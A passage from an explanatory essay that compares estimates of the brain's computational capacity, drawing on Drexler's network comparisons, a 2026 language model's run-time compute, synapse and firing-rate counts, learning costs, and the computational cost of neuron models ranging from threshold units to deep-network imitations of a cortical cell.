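So the 10^10 FLOP/s is an estimate for human-level performance on ImageNet, and recognising objects in general may take more computation. How much more is hard to say, because these errors don't show whether the network was too small or had the wrong training. If better training fixes a mistake, the finished network may need no more computation, but if the fix requires a much larger network, the estimate for the brain rises by the same factor.

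### Drexler's three comparisons

The engineer Eric Drexler extended the method beyond vision in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He asked whether a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could exceed the basic capacity of the human brain. He chose that speed because a laboratory could afford it. In 2017, Nvidia sold a machine rated at 0.96 × 10^15 FLOP/s for about $150,000.

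For each task, Drexler calculates what fraction of a machine and what fraction of the brain it uses, without equating a spike or a synapse with a number of operations. The machine's fraction is the share of 10^15 FLOP/s that a network needs to do the task at human speed. The brain's fraction is the share of its current activity that the same task would take up. Dividing the brain's fraction by the machine's gives the ratio of the machine's capacity to the brain's. For example, if naming pictures takes a thousandth of the brain and a hundred-thousandth of the machine, the machine has the capacity of a hundred brains.

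He argues that this compares like with like. Networks and the machines that run them share the same limits on moving data, so those limits largely cancel out within the machine's fraction. The peculiarities of neurons largely cancel out within the brain's fraction in the same way. This is an advantage over counting synapses, although a larger and more integrated system might have to move more data per operation than a small network does.

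| Task and network | Computation at human speed | Fraction of 10^15 FLOP/s | Assumed fraction of the brain | Machine ÷ brain | Implied brain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming images (Google's Inception), 10 a second | 10^10 FLOP/s | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Transcribing speech (Baidu's Deep Speech 2) | 10^9 FLOP/s | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Translating (Google's neural translation), one sentence a second | 10^11 FLOP/s | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 | 10^13 FLOP/s |

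The last column restates Drexler's ratios as totals for the brain. As a cross-check, he converted Moravec's retina figure to the same scale and got a ratio of about 10. He thought 100 or more would be fairer, because he presumed that average brain tissue is less active than an equal volume of working retina. He concluded that machines with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equal or exceed the brain in raw capacity.

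### How small the slice can be

The main objection is that each network does only a small part of what the corresponding brain area does. Inception names an object but doesn't judge how far away it is or whether it would bear a person's weight. Deep Speech 2 transcribes speech without following the argument. Drexler agrees that no neural system performs the same task as a machine, and the fractions of the brain he uses in his comparisons already allow for this. He takes the visual cortex to be more than 10 per cent of the brain and credits Inception with the work of only 1 per cent of it. For speech, he credits the network with the work of a tenth of the relevant cortex, which he puts at more than 1 per cent of the brain. For translation, he assumes that vocabulary, syntax and idiom take up to 1 per cent of the brain's activity, excluding any broader understanding of the text.

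These allowances are guesses, as he says, and he invites readers to substitute their own. For the brain to beat the machine in this comparison, the fraction used for images would have to be below one hundred-thousandth of the brain, which is about a million neurons, or a ten-thousandth of the visual cortex on his figures. The threshold for speech is a millionth of the brain, about 100,000 neurons, and for translation it is a ten-thousandth, about ten million.

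No one has shown that 100,000 cortical neurons devoted to the task couldn't take dictation in English as accurately as a person, though it would be surprising if they could. Testing this would require training a small piece of cortex for a single task and measuring its performance, which nobody knows how to do.

Drexler argues that because his tasks agree, reversing his conclusion would mean claiming that a whole range of substantial tasks each take an implausibly small share of the brain. His conclusion would hold even if his fractions were too high by a hundredfold for images and translation and a thousandfold for speech. But errors in the three fractions aren't independent, so errors that large on all three tasks are less unlikely than they would otherwise be. One person chose all three fractions, and all three networks leave out what the picture, the speech or the sentence means to someone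 who has to act on it. If working out that meaning accounts for nearly all the brain's work in perception and language, all three fractions are too high.

He also leaves out the formation of long-term memories, because people and machines learn so differently. His ratios therefore compare a brain performing a task with a network that has already been trained, and exclude the computation the brain uses to learn.

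One of his simplifications works against his conclusion. He uses a brain area's volume as a proxy for its share of the brain's activity, but brain scans show that activity rises in the areas a task uses. Their true share during the task may therefore be higher than their share by volume, which would lower the estimate for the brain.

Estimates based on the brain's structure are much higher. According to Drexler, the levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom considered for brain emulation correspond to 10^15, 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP/s, compared with his own estimate of 10^12 to 10^13. The gap could mean that copying neurons uses much more computation than their function requires. It could equally mean that the networks he compared with the brain perform far less of that function than he assumed.

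### A language model of 2026

Drexler's networks each did one task, whereas a current language model does many, so it should correspond to a larger part of the brain. Its run-time compute is easy to work out if the developer publishes the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted in training and play roughly the role of synaptic weights. Mistral (2026) lists Mistral Large 4, which anyone can download, as having 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time.

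The difference between the two counts comes from a design called a mixture of experts. The model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. The smaller Mistral Small 4, for example, uses 4 of its 128 experts per token, so about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active. Drexler compared this design to the way the brain activates different tissue for different tasks.

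To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP. The calculation for Mistral Large 4 is then:

- 52 billion active parameters × 2 FLOP = about 10^11 FLOP per token.
- 10^11 FLOP per token × 10 tokens per second = about 10^12 FLOP/s.
- 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = about a thousandth.

Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, about three times the speed of ordinary conversation. The smaller model needs only about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s at the same rate. These models still require a lot of computation by the standards of Drexler's examples. The larger one uses about as much computation on a single token as Google's translation network used on a sentence.

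The 2-FLOP rule leaves out the computation needed to compare each new token with earlier text, which a standard language model does in every layer. In a model with 60 layers that uses 8,000 numbers per token for these comparisons, 10,000 tokens of earlier text would add about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per new token, a fifth of the figure calculated above for the larger model. A million tokens, the most that Mistral Large 4 accepts, would add 2 × 10^12, or about twenty times that figure. Many designs avoid part of this by comparing each new token with only some of the earlier text, but a very long document can still raise the total from 10^12 towards 10^13 FLOP/s.

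### What the model's cost implies

If a language model matches people at a task, its run-time compute is enough for that task, and we don't need to guess what fraction of the brain the task uses. For example, if a model that uses as much compute as Mistral Large 4 translates a contract as well as a good translator, then 10^12 FLOP/s is enough to translate contracts at the model's speed, however much computation the translator's brain does. This is firmer than any estimate from anatomy, but it covers only tasks on which someone has compared the model with people. Mistral describes its smaller model as suited to chat, coding, complex reasoning and tasks in which the model acts on a user's behalf, but a model can be useful for all of these without matching a professional at any of them.

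Estimating the whole brain's computation from the model's again depends on what fraction of the brain does the same job as the model. The model's computation does not cover balance, hand movements, regulation of the body, or the kind of learning that makes a person better at a job after a month. The model's parameters stay fixed while it runs. It can consult a million tokens of notes, which may replace some of that learning, though not obviously all of it.

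Reasoning changes the estimate more than any of these factors, because many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a person answers a question in ten seconds and a model needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning to do equally well. To finish in the same time, the model must process 1,000 tokens a second, which takes about 10^14 FLOP/s. If it needs 100,000 tokens, that rises to about 10^15 FLOP/s.

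The table divides both the plain reply and the 10,000-token case by three possible fractions of the brain.

| Fraction of the brain that does the model's job | Plain reply, 10^12 FLOP/s | Long reasoning, 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^14 | 10^16 |
| 10% | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| 100% | 10^12 | 10^14 |

If a model that reasons at length does the work of 1 per cent of a brain, the fraction Drexler chose for translation, the whole brain would be ten times as powerful as his 10^15 FLOP/s machine. But such a model solves hard problems, so it presumably does the work of more than 1 per cent of a brain, and at 10 per cent the brain and the machine would be equally powerful. These models therefore support his conclusion less strongly than the networks he used, which needed at most 0.01 per cent of the machine's capacity.

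The compute budget grows with the length of the task. A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, enough for Mistral Large 4 to generate about 35 million tokens. If a task takes a person an hour, the model could write hundreds of long drafts and chains of reasoning in that time within that budget, if the hardware can run them in parallel.

Running several copies at once affects the estimate only if the copies work on the same problem. If a hundred copies attempt a problem and a program picks the best answer, the compute needed to match one person is the total for all hundred. Copies that serve different users are counted separately, at 10^12 FLOP/s each. Counting only arithmetic, a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could run about a thousand of these plain conversations at once.

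Running copies of a model can share the memory that stores its parameters, even when each copy must do its own arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up about a terabyte, which would fill roughly thirty of the V100 processors that Carlsmith used as his yardstick. Together those processors could perform about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, some three thousand times what one conversation needs, so operators run many conversations on the same stored parameters. Shiller gives the example of one model on one cluster of processors that keeps up conversations for a hundred virtual friends. A brain can't divide itself in this way, so the hardware that holds one copy of such a model may handle as many conversations as thousands of people could, even if it couldn't do everything that one person does.

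## Counting signals at synapses

Scaling up from a trained network requires a guess about what fraction of the brain does the network's job. Researchers can avoid this guess by counting the signals that pass between neurons in the whole brain and assigning a cost to each one. This is the simplest form of the mechanistic method, and the most common way to estimate the brain's computation:

- brain's requirement = number of synapses × average spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per synaptic event

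Carlsmith's values for the three factors give a range of four orders of magnitude:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second.
- 10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The number of synapses and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten to this range, and the number of FLOP per event contributes a factor of a hundred. On a logarithmic scale, the middle values are about 3 × 10^14 synapses, one spike every three seconds and 10 FLOP per event, which multiply to 10^15 FLOP/s.

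The formula covers only what happens at synapses. A full model must also calculate when each neuron fires, and the amount of computation this takes depends on how detailed the model neuron is.

### Synapses and firing rates

Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, too small to see without an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. Even so, most estimates fall within Carlsmith's range, and AI Impacts suggests 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.

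Firing rates have caused more disagreement. Several early authors assumed 100 or more spikes a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, and researchers have driven cells in slices of human cortex to more than 300 spikes a second, but most rates recorded in living animals are between 0.01 and 10.

Peter Lennie argued in 2003 that the brain can't afford high average rates because spikes use too much energy. He estimated that each spike costs about 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel. The figures that Carlsmith quotes from him are enough to retrace the argument approximately:

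- The cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute, or 5.7 × 10^19 a second.
- Spikes account for about 13 per cent of this, or 7.4 × 10^18 a second.
- 7.4 × 10^18 ÷ 2.4 × 10^9 = about 3 × 10^9 spikes a second in the whole cortex.
- The brain has about 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, most of them in the cortex, so each fires about 0.18 times a second.

Lennie's own result was an average of 0.16 spikes a second. He also calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At 0.16, spikes take 13 per cent of the cortex's energy, so at 1.8 they would take about 146 per cent of what the cortex uses now. The other 87 per cent would still be needed, which brings the total to 2.3 times the cortex's current use. Since the cortex accounts for 44 per cent of the brain's energy use, this is slightly more than the whole brain uses. An average of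 13 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole body uses.

The energy a spike uses is only known approximately, so Lennie repeated the calculation with values that all tended to understate it. This raised the average firing rate only to 0.94 spikes per second. For the true average to be 10, his estimates of the rate would have to be too low by a factor of 10 to 60.

Direct recordings probably overstate the average firing rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted nevertheless tended to use 1 to 10 spikes a second. He gave more weight to the energy argument and chose 0.1 to 1. An average of 10 spikes a second would raise the top of his range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

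Lennie's result applies to neurons in the cortex, while the formula needs an average over all the brain's synapses. Some neurons elsewhere, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, fire much more often. If neurons that fire more often also have more outgoing synapses, the average synapse receives signals at a higher rate than the average neuron fires. But a spike that reaches more synapses uses more energy. The brain may therefore be unable to combine 10,000 synapses per neuron with a high firing rate, in which case an estimate shouldn't use the upper values for both factors together.

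### One addition or forty operations

The simplest model needs one FLOP per event, to add the synaptic weight. It doesn't need to multiply because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Artificial networks use two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, because their units' activity is a graded number. That number corresponds roughly to a firing rate, which a neuron needs several spikes to convey, so two operations per connection would mean fewer than two per spike.

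The addition doesn't have to be very precise. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Sharma gives this as 4.7 distinguishable states, which confuses bits with states. Other researchers suggest that some synapses have as few as two strengths, or one bit. Christof Koch suggested 6 to 7 bits for the voltage of the receiving cell. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, so his totals count lower-precision operations than the 32-bit FLOP used in many chip ratings.

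In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that each event requires much more computation, because channels in the receiving cell open and then close, making a spike's effect rise and fade over about 20 milliseconds. He modelled this with a second-order filter, a calculation that tracks the rise and fall, and estimated that it takes at least 40 FLOP per event. Carlsmith wasn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but two operations per millisecond for 20 milliseconds would come to 40.

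The timing of spikes can matter because two that arrive together push a neuron closer to firing than two that arrive far apart. But a program may not need a separate filter for each event. If the synapses on a neuron share the same time course and their effects add, the program can sum the arriving weights first and filter the total. Filtering the totals takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, at two operations per millisecond for each of 10^11 neurons. Separate filters would take about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s at Sarpeshkar's rate of 1.2 × 10^15 events a second. The shortcut fails where synapses on the same neuron affect one another. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected that models could summarise these interactions fairly easily or leave them out.

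Real synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter ranges from under 10 per cent at some synapses to over 90 per cent at others. Paul Christiano thought a program could imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers, and most network models omit the randomness. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways. Carlsmith's upper value of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's filter and leaves some room for such complications.

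### Updating every synapse each millisecond

The formula charges nothing for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened there. With an interval of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, the calculation becomes:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 updates per second × 1 FLOP = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

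If every synapse is updated each millisecond, the firing rate doesn't affect the total. At one spike a second, 999 of every 1,000 updates are to synapses where no spike has arrived. Updating every tenth of a millisecond would multiply the total by ten, as would using ten FLOP per update. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes ten FLOP for each of 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second, or 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that this is inconsistent with their published figure of 10^18 for that kind of simulation.

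Whether the extra updates are necessary depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If the weight stays constant, there is nothing to calculate. If a quantity fades at a steady proportional rate, a program can record the time of the last spike and calculate what remains in one step when the next arrives. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built a large cortical simulation in 2009 that updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived. Frequent updates would be harder to avoid if a synapse contained many chemicals that continually affected one another and changed its response to the next spike. Carlsmith assumes these updates are avoidable, and acknowledges that his range depends heavily on that assumption.

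### The budget for learning

A program that learns must calculate changes to its weights as well as use them. Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning. The upper limit is the same as for transmission, so if both are at that limit, learning doubles the total.

The growth of new connections adds very little to the computation required because it is slow. Zuo and colleagues found that adult mice lost and replaced 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, over two weeks. If 5 per cent of human synapses are replaced every two weeks and each synapse receives a spike every ten seconds, each receives about 2.4 million spikes for every replacement. A program could use 100,000 FLOP for each replacement and add about 4 per cent to an estimate of one FLOP per spike received.

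Existing synapses change strength more often, and the computation this takes depends on the learning rule. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. This backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning roughly doubles the total.

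Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate model of the synapse in 2016, with several internal variables that change at different speeds. This lets a network learn new things without quickly overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that it requires 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. When Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables per synapse to a learning program, its running time increased only 1.5- to 2-fold.

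Energy use also suggests that learning adds a modest amount of computation. By Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, and learning shares the rest with everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the computation needed for signalling alone. This is weak evidence, because a process that uses little energy can still take a great deal of computation to simulate.

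Learning may also require more computation than its slowness suggests. A synapse may rarely change strength but keep a continuous record of its recent activity, which determines when it changes. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. If a program had to update these records every millisecond, learning alone would take at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses. Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, and Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate.

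### Slow signals, glia and gap junctions

The brain has many signals besides spikes at synapses, and some of them clearly affect behaviour. Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for them because he thinks each is slower, less precisely targeted, rarer or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks than spikes at synapses.

The argument works best for neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Many are neuropeptides, which disperse slowly through the space between cells, sometimes over minutes. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet. A program could represent such a signal with one slowly changing number for a whole region, so the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought that global signals would add little computation even if they were very important.

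However, the cortex contains dozens of distinct neuropeptide networks, and Adam Marblestone, one of Carlsmith's advisers, thought it hard to rule out that so many slow processes together require a lot of computation. Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits in crustaceans, objected to the sharp division between fast and slow processes. She said the division partly reflects the limits of experiments and computers, and that fast and slow processes interact in real nervous systems.

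Glia are non-neuronal brain cells that biologists long thought mainly supported neurons. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one that textbooks used to claim. If each glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, including glia would roughly double the total. They probably need less, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

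Counting cells could still understate the role of glia. Astrocytes, a star-shaped kind of glia, can respond to neural activity in about 120 milliseconds, and a human astrocyte may contact two million synapses. In zebrafish, astrocytes detect when the animal's efforts are failing and cause it to change its behaviour. Sharma writes that including glia and neuromodulators, along with processing in dendrites, raises estimates by orders of magnitude, but gives no separate figures for them.

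Gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between cells, pass signals continuously and in a fraction of a millisecond, so an estimate can't exclude them for being too slow. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, told Carlsmith that a program could model a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, it would require as much computation as a thousand chemical synapses that each receive one spike a second. Gap junctions would need less computation in total only if they were more than a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. They are less common, but Carlsmith has no count showing whether they are that rare, and he relies mainly on his impression that neuroscientists treat them as minor.

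Electric fields may also carry signals, because active neurons slightly alter the voltage of their neighbours. The change is less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs about 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold, and such a small effect may be lost in the noise of a living brain. Simulating the fields in detail could take a lot of computation, though, so the case for leaving them out of an estimate depends on their being unimportant as well as weak.

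### Why the earlier counts agree

Estimates made with this formula go back to at least 1989. The table gives the inputs for seven of them, mostly from the passages that Carlsmith quotes. They include estimates by the engineer Carver Mead and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as by authors already mentioned.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Cost per event | Published total per second |
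|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Mead 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits, each counted as an operation | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil 2005, upper bound | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 calculations | 10^19 |
| Sarpeshkar 2010, lower bound | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | at least 50 FLOP | 6 × 10^16 |
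| Tegmark 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |

Mead's inputs multiply to 10^17, ten times his total, so at least one of his figures must be wrong. Sarpeshkar counts 50 FLOP, 40 for the filter and 10 for learning. Kurzweil's 1,000 calculations cover interactions between signals in the dendrites, and his total is an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality.

Four of the seven totals lie between 10^16 and 6 × 10^16, but they are not independent evidence, because all six authors assume that computation in the brain consists mainly of spikes arriving at synapses. If that assumption is wrong, all their estimates are wrong.

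The totals are also similar partly because differences in the assumptions cancel out. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil in 1999, but Kurzweil assumed a firing rate twenty times as high. Sarpeshkar assumed a lower rate than either but much more computation per event. If all three had used Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second, Merkle's total would be 1.6 × 10^14, Kurzweil's 1.6 × 10^13 and Sarpeshkar's 1.9 × 10^15. The highest would be 120 times the lowest, whereas the published totals differ by a factor of six.

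Merkle also estimated the rate of synaptic events from the energy a spike uses to travel a given distance and the number of synapses along that distance. This gave about 2 × 10^15 events a second, a fifth of his first estimate. It is a partly independent check on the number of events, but it doesn't measure how much computation each one represents.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), a paper on hardware modelled on nervous systems, gets a much higher range by using the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire instead of the average. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second, which gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. With 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the result would be about 10^13 to 10^15, the same as Carlsmith's range at one FLOP per event. No brain could supply the energy for all its neurons to fire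 at the maximum rate, though that rate would suit a machine that updates every connection about once a millisecond.

A second calculation in that paper starts from 7.5 exabytes of storage and gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Even with 10^15 synapses, that much storage would be 7,500 bytes per synapse, while Carlsmith assumes one byte.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and its later use

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer with the right software to match the brain's performance. He put the probability that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. These probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence. He based them on all four methods but gave most weight to the mechanistic one.

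He found stronger reasons to think his range of 10^13 to 10^17 was too high than to think it was too low. One is that counting small parts can greatly overstate what a machine does. Counting one FLOP per cycle for each of a V100 chip's 2 × 10^10 transistors, at 10^9 cycles a second, would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity. Neurons may also be redundant. One study suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, so a program might be able to model the group without modelling each cell.

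The comparison with a chip shows that the method can overestimate, but not that it does so for the brain. Carlsmith also notes that a model built without understanding the system might leave out something essential. His experts were not a representative sample, and he thought his way of finding them probably favoured people who expect lower requirements.

The budgets for transmission and learning have similar ranges partly because of how he chose them. He started with one FLOP per synaptic event, then observed that 10 to 100 times as much would cover various complications. The similarity therefore doesn't show that separate investigations reached the same answer.

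His two probabilities are consistent with a nearly 50% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little, but later writers have often used the 10^15 figure alone. Shiller uses it as the human benchmark when he estimates how many digital minds future chips could run. If the true requirement were 10^17 FLOP/s, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many human-level minds as this benchmark implies.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate the run-time compute for the hardest tasks to automate. It converts the figure to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, then raises this to 10^24, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, because the brain is "known to be highly efficient". It gives an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude in either direction. An increase makes sense if AI software will need more computation than the brain's methods do, but the brain's low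 energy use would not justify it, because Carlsmith already estimates what a computer would need. *GATE* also describes his figure as what the brain "does the equivalent of", an interpretation he explicitly rejects.

Sharma uses a figure of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, the central value of a range from 10^15 to 10^17. The bottom of that range counts only spikes that cross synapses, yet it equals the top of Carlsmith's range when each of these events is counted as one FLOP. Sharma estimates that machine learning used between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s of the world's computing capacity in 2024. That is equivalent to between 180,000 and 1.1 million brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each, or ten times as many at 10^15.

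## How much detail a model neuron needs

Counting synaptic events covers the signals that reach a neuron but leaves out the computation needed to determine when the neuron fires. Neuroscientists calculate this with models that range from a single comparison to a simulation of every branch of the cell. For 10^11 neurons, these models require from 10^13 to perhaps 10^24 FLOP/s.

Recalculating neurons' states takes a non-negligible share of a simulation's computation, because these updates are roughly as numerous as the spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but an average synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, while a simulation typically recalculates each neuron's state a thousand times a second or more.

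### Five models and their costs

Carlsmith estimated what five models would require if every neuron in the brain needed the same one.

| Model | Computation per time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 FLOP per 1 ms | 1.3 × 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10^6 | about 10^17 |
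| Deep network that imitates a cortical cell | 2 × 10^7 FLOP per 1 ms | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed compartmental model | perhaps 10^10 FLOP per 1 ms | perhaps 10^13 | perhaps 10^24 |

The threshold unit is the standard component of artificial networks. It outputs its total input when that input is above zero, and zero otherwise. The output represents a firing rate, so updating it every 10 milliseconds may be enough.

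Eugene Izhikevich's model produces individual spikes from two equations:

- v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
- u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the cell's voltage in millivolts, I is the input, and u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. The prime marks a rate of change. When v reaches 30, the program records a spike, resets v to a fixed value and increases u. Different settings of the constants make the model fire steadily, in bursts, or more and more slowly. A simpler "integrate-and-fire" model adds up inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Izhikevich advised against it because it can't reproduce some basic behaviour of cortical cells, such as the way many of them fire more and more slowly under a constant input.

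The model Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 calculates the flow of ions through channels that open and close depending on the cell's voltage, so its equations produce the spike without a separate rule. The single-compartment version treats the whole cell as a point with one voltage. A detailed compartmental model divides the dendrites into many short segments, each with its own voltage and channels.

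The first three rows cover only the calculation of when a neuron fires, so the computation for synaptic events is extra. The last two include the arriving signals. The final figure is especially rough because Carlsmith derived it from a report that the deep network ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartmental model, and running times depend on the hardware and software as well as the number of operations.

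How often a model neuron is computed can matter as much as which model is used. Rahul Sarpeshkar counted 1,200 FLOP, enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, only when a neuron fires. At his assumed rate of five spikes a second, the brain needs 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, compared with 10^17 if the model runs continuously. Paul Christiano similarly suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then calculate its spikes for the whole period at once.

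Hansel and colleagues found that some simulations of integrate-and-fire networks need time steps of about a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce how the neurons synchronise. Using steps that short instead of one-millisecond steps would raise an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^18. However, Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps, and his networks of simple spiking neurons can recognise digits and predict sequences.

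### A cortical cell as a deep network

The deep network in the table comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They asked how large an artificial network has to be to produce the same spikes as one cortical neuron when given the same incoming signals, and proposed using that size as an index of the neuron's computational power.

Nobody can record all the inputs to a living neuron, so the researchers trained their networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one. The simulation is of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron with long branching dendrites, from layer 5 of the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. Each compartment of its dendrites has up to twelve kinds of ion channel. The researchers placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment, for a total of 1,278 synapses, and sent random spikes to them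 at rates that varied over time. They recorded the cell's voltage and output spikes, then trained the networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond.

To check the method, they first imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate. Fully connected networks failed even when they were wide and deep, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. This kind of network applies the same filters at every moment of the input.

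The network explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. For spikes, the researchers measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher chance of a spike to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. The network scored 0.9911, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which are channels that respond to a neurotransmitter but let current through only if the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of a spike at one synapse therefore depends on what neighbouring synapses have just received. NMDA currents also last longer, fading over about 70 milliseconds in this simulation, compared with 3 milliseconds for AMPA currents. When Beniaguev and his co-authors removed the NMDA currents, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the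 seven-layer network had on the full cell.

They also tested a single branch, with nine NMDA synapses, of another cell from mouse visual cortex. Four hidden units were enough to imitate the branch, and one of them responded to spikes arriving in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. So a branch can distinguish the order of its inputs even though imitating it takes little computation, and seven layers were necessary only for the whole tree.

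Carlsmith worked out what the large network requires:

- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiplications and additions per millisecond.
- Remaining six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million per millisecond.
- Total: about 10^7 multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.
- 2 × 10^10 × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

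More than 60 per cent of this goes to the first layer, which processes the last 35 milliseconds of every input again at every time step, so a single-layer network with the same width and input window would still need well over half as much computation. The network's depth shows that the cell combines its inputs in a complicated way, but the later layers account for the smaller part of the FLOP/s.

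Counting units can greatly understate the computation a network needs. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 classical artificial neurons. If each were a simple threshold unit using 100 FLOP/s, 900 of them would need only 90,000 FLOP/s. The network needs 200,000 times as much because it updates every millisecond and each unit in its first layer takes 44,730 numbers as input.

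Carlsmith did not treat the result as strong evidence for a high requirement, because it came from a single, then unpublished, study and because a better search might find a smaller network. Beniaguev and colleagues made the same point about network size, calling theirs an upper bound, and released their data so that others could try to improve on it. The study was later published in *Neuron*, according to ELSC's *Paper of the month* (2021).

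### The same cell with a few thousand parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used those data to train a model designed to work more like a neuron. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has a memory of about twenty values that fade at different speeds. At each time step, a small network with one hidden layer uses these values and the arriving signals to update the memory. The memory holds what the model needs from the past, so the model doesn't need to reread old input.

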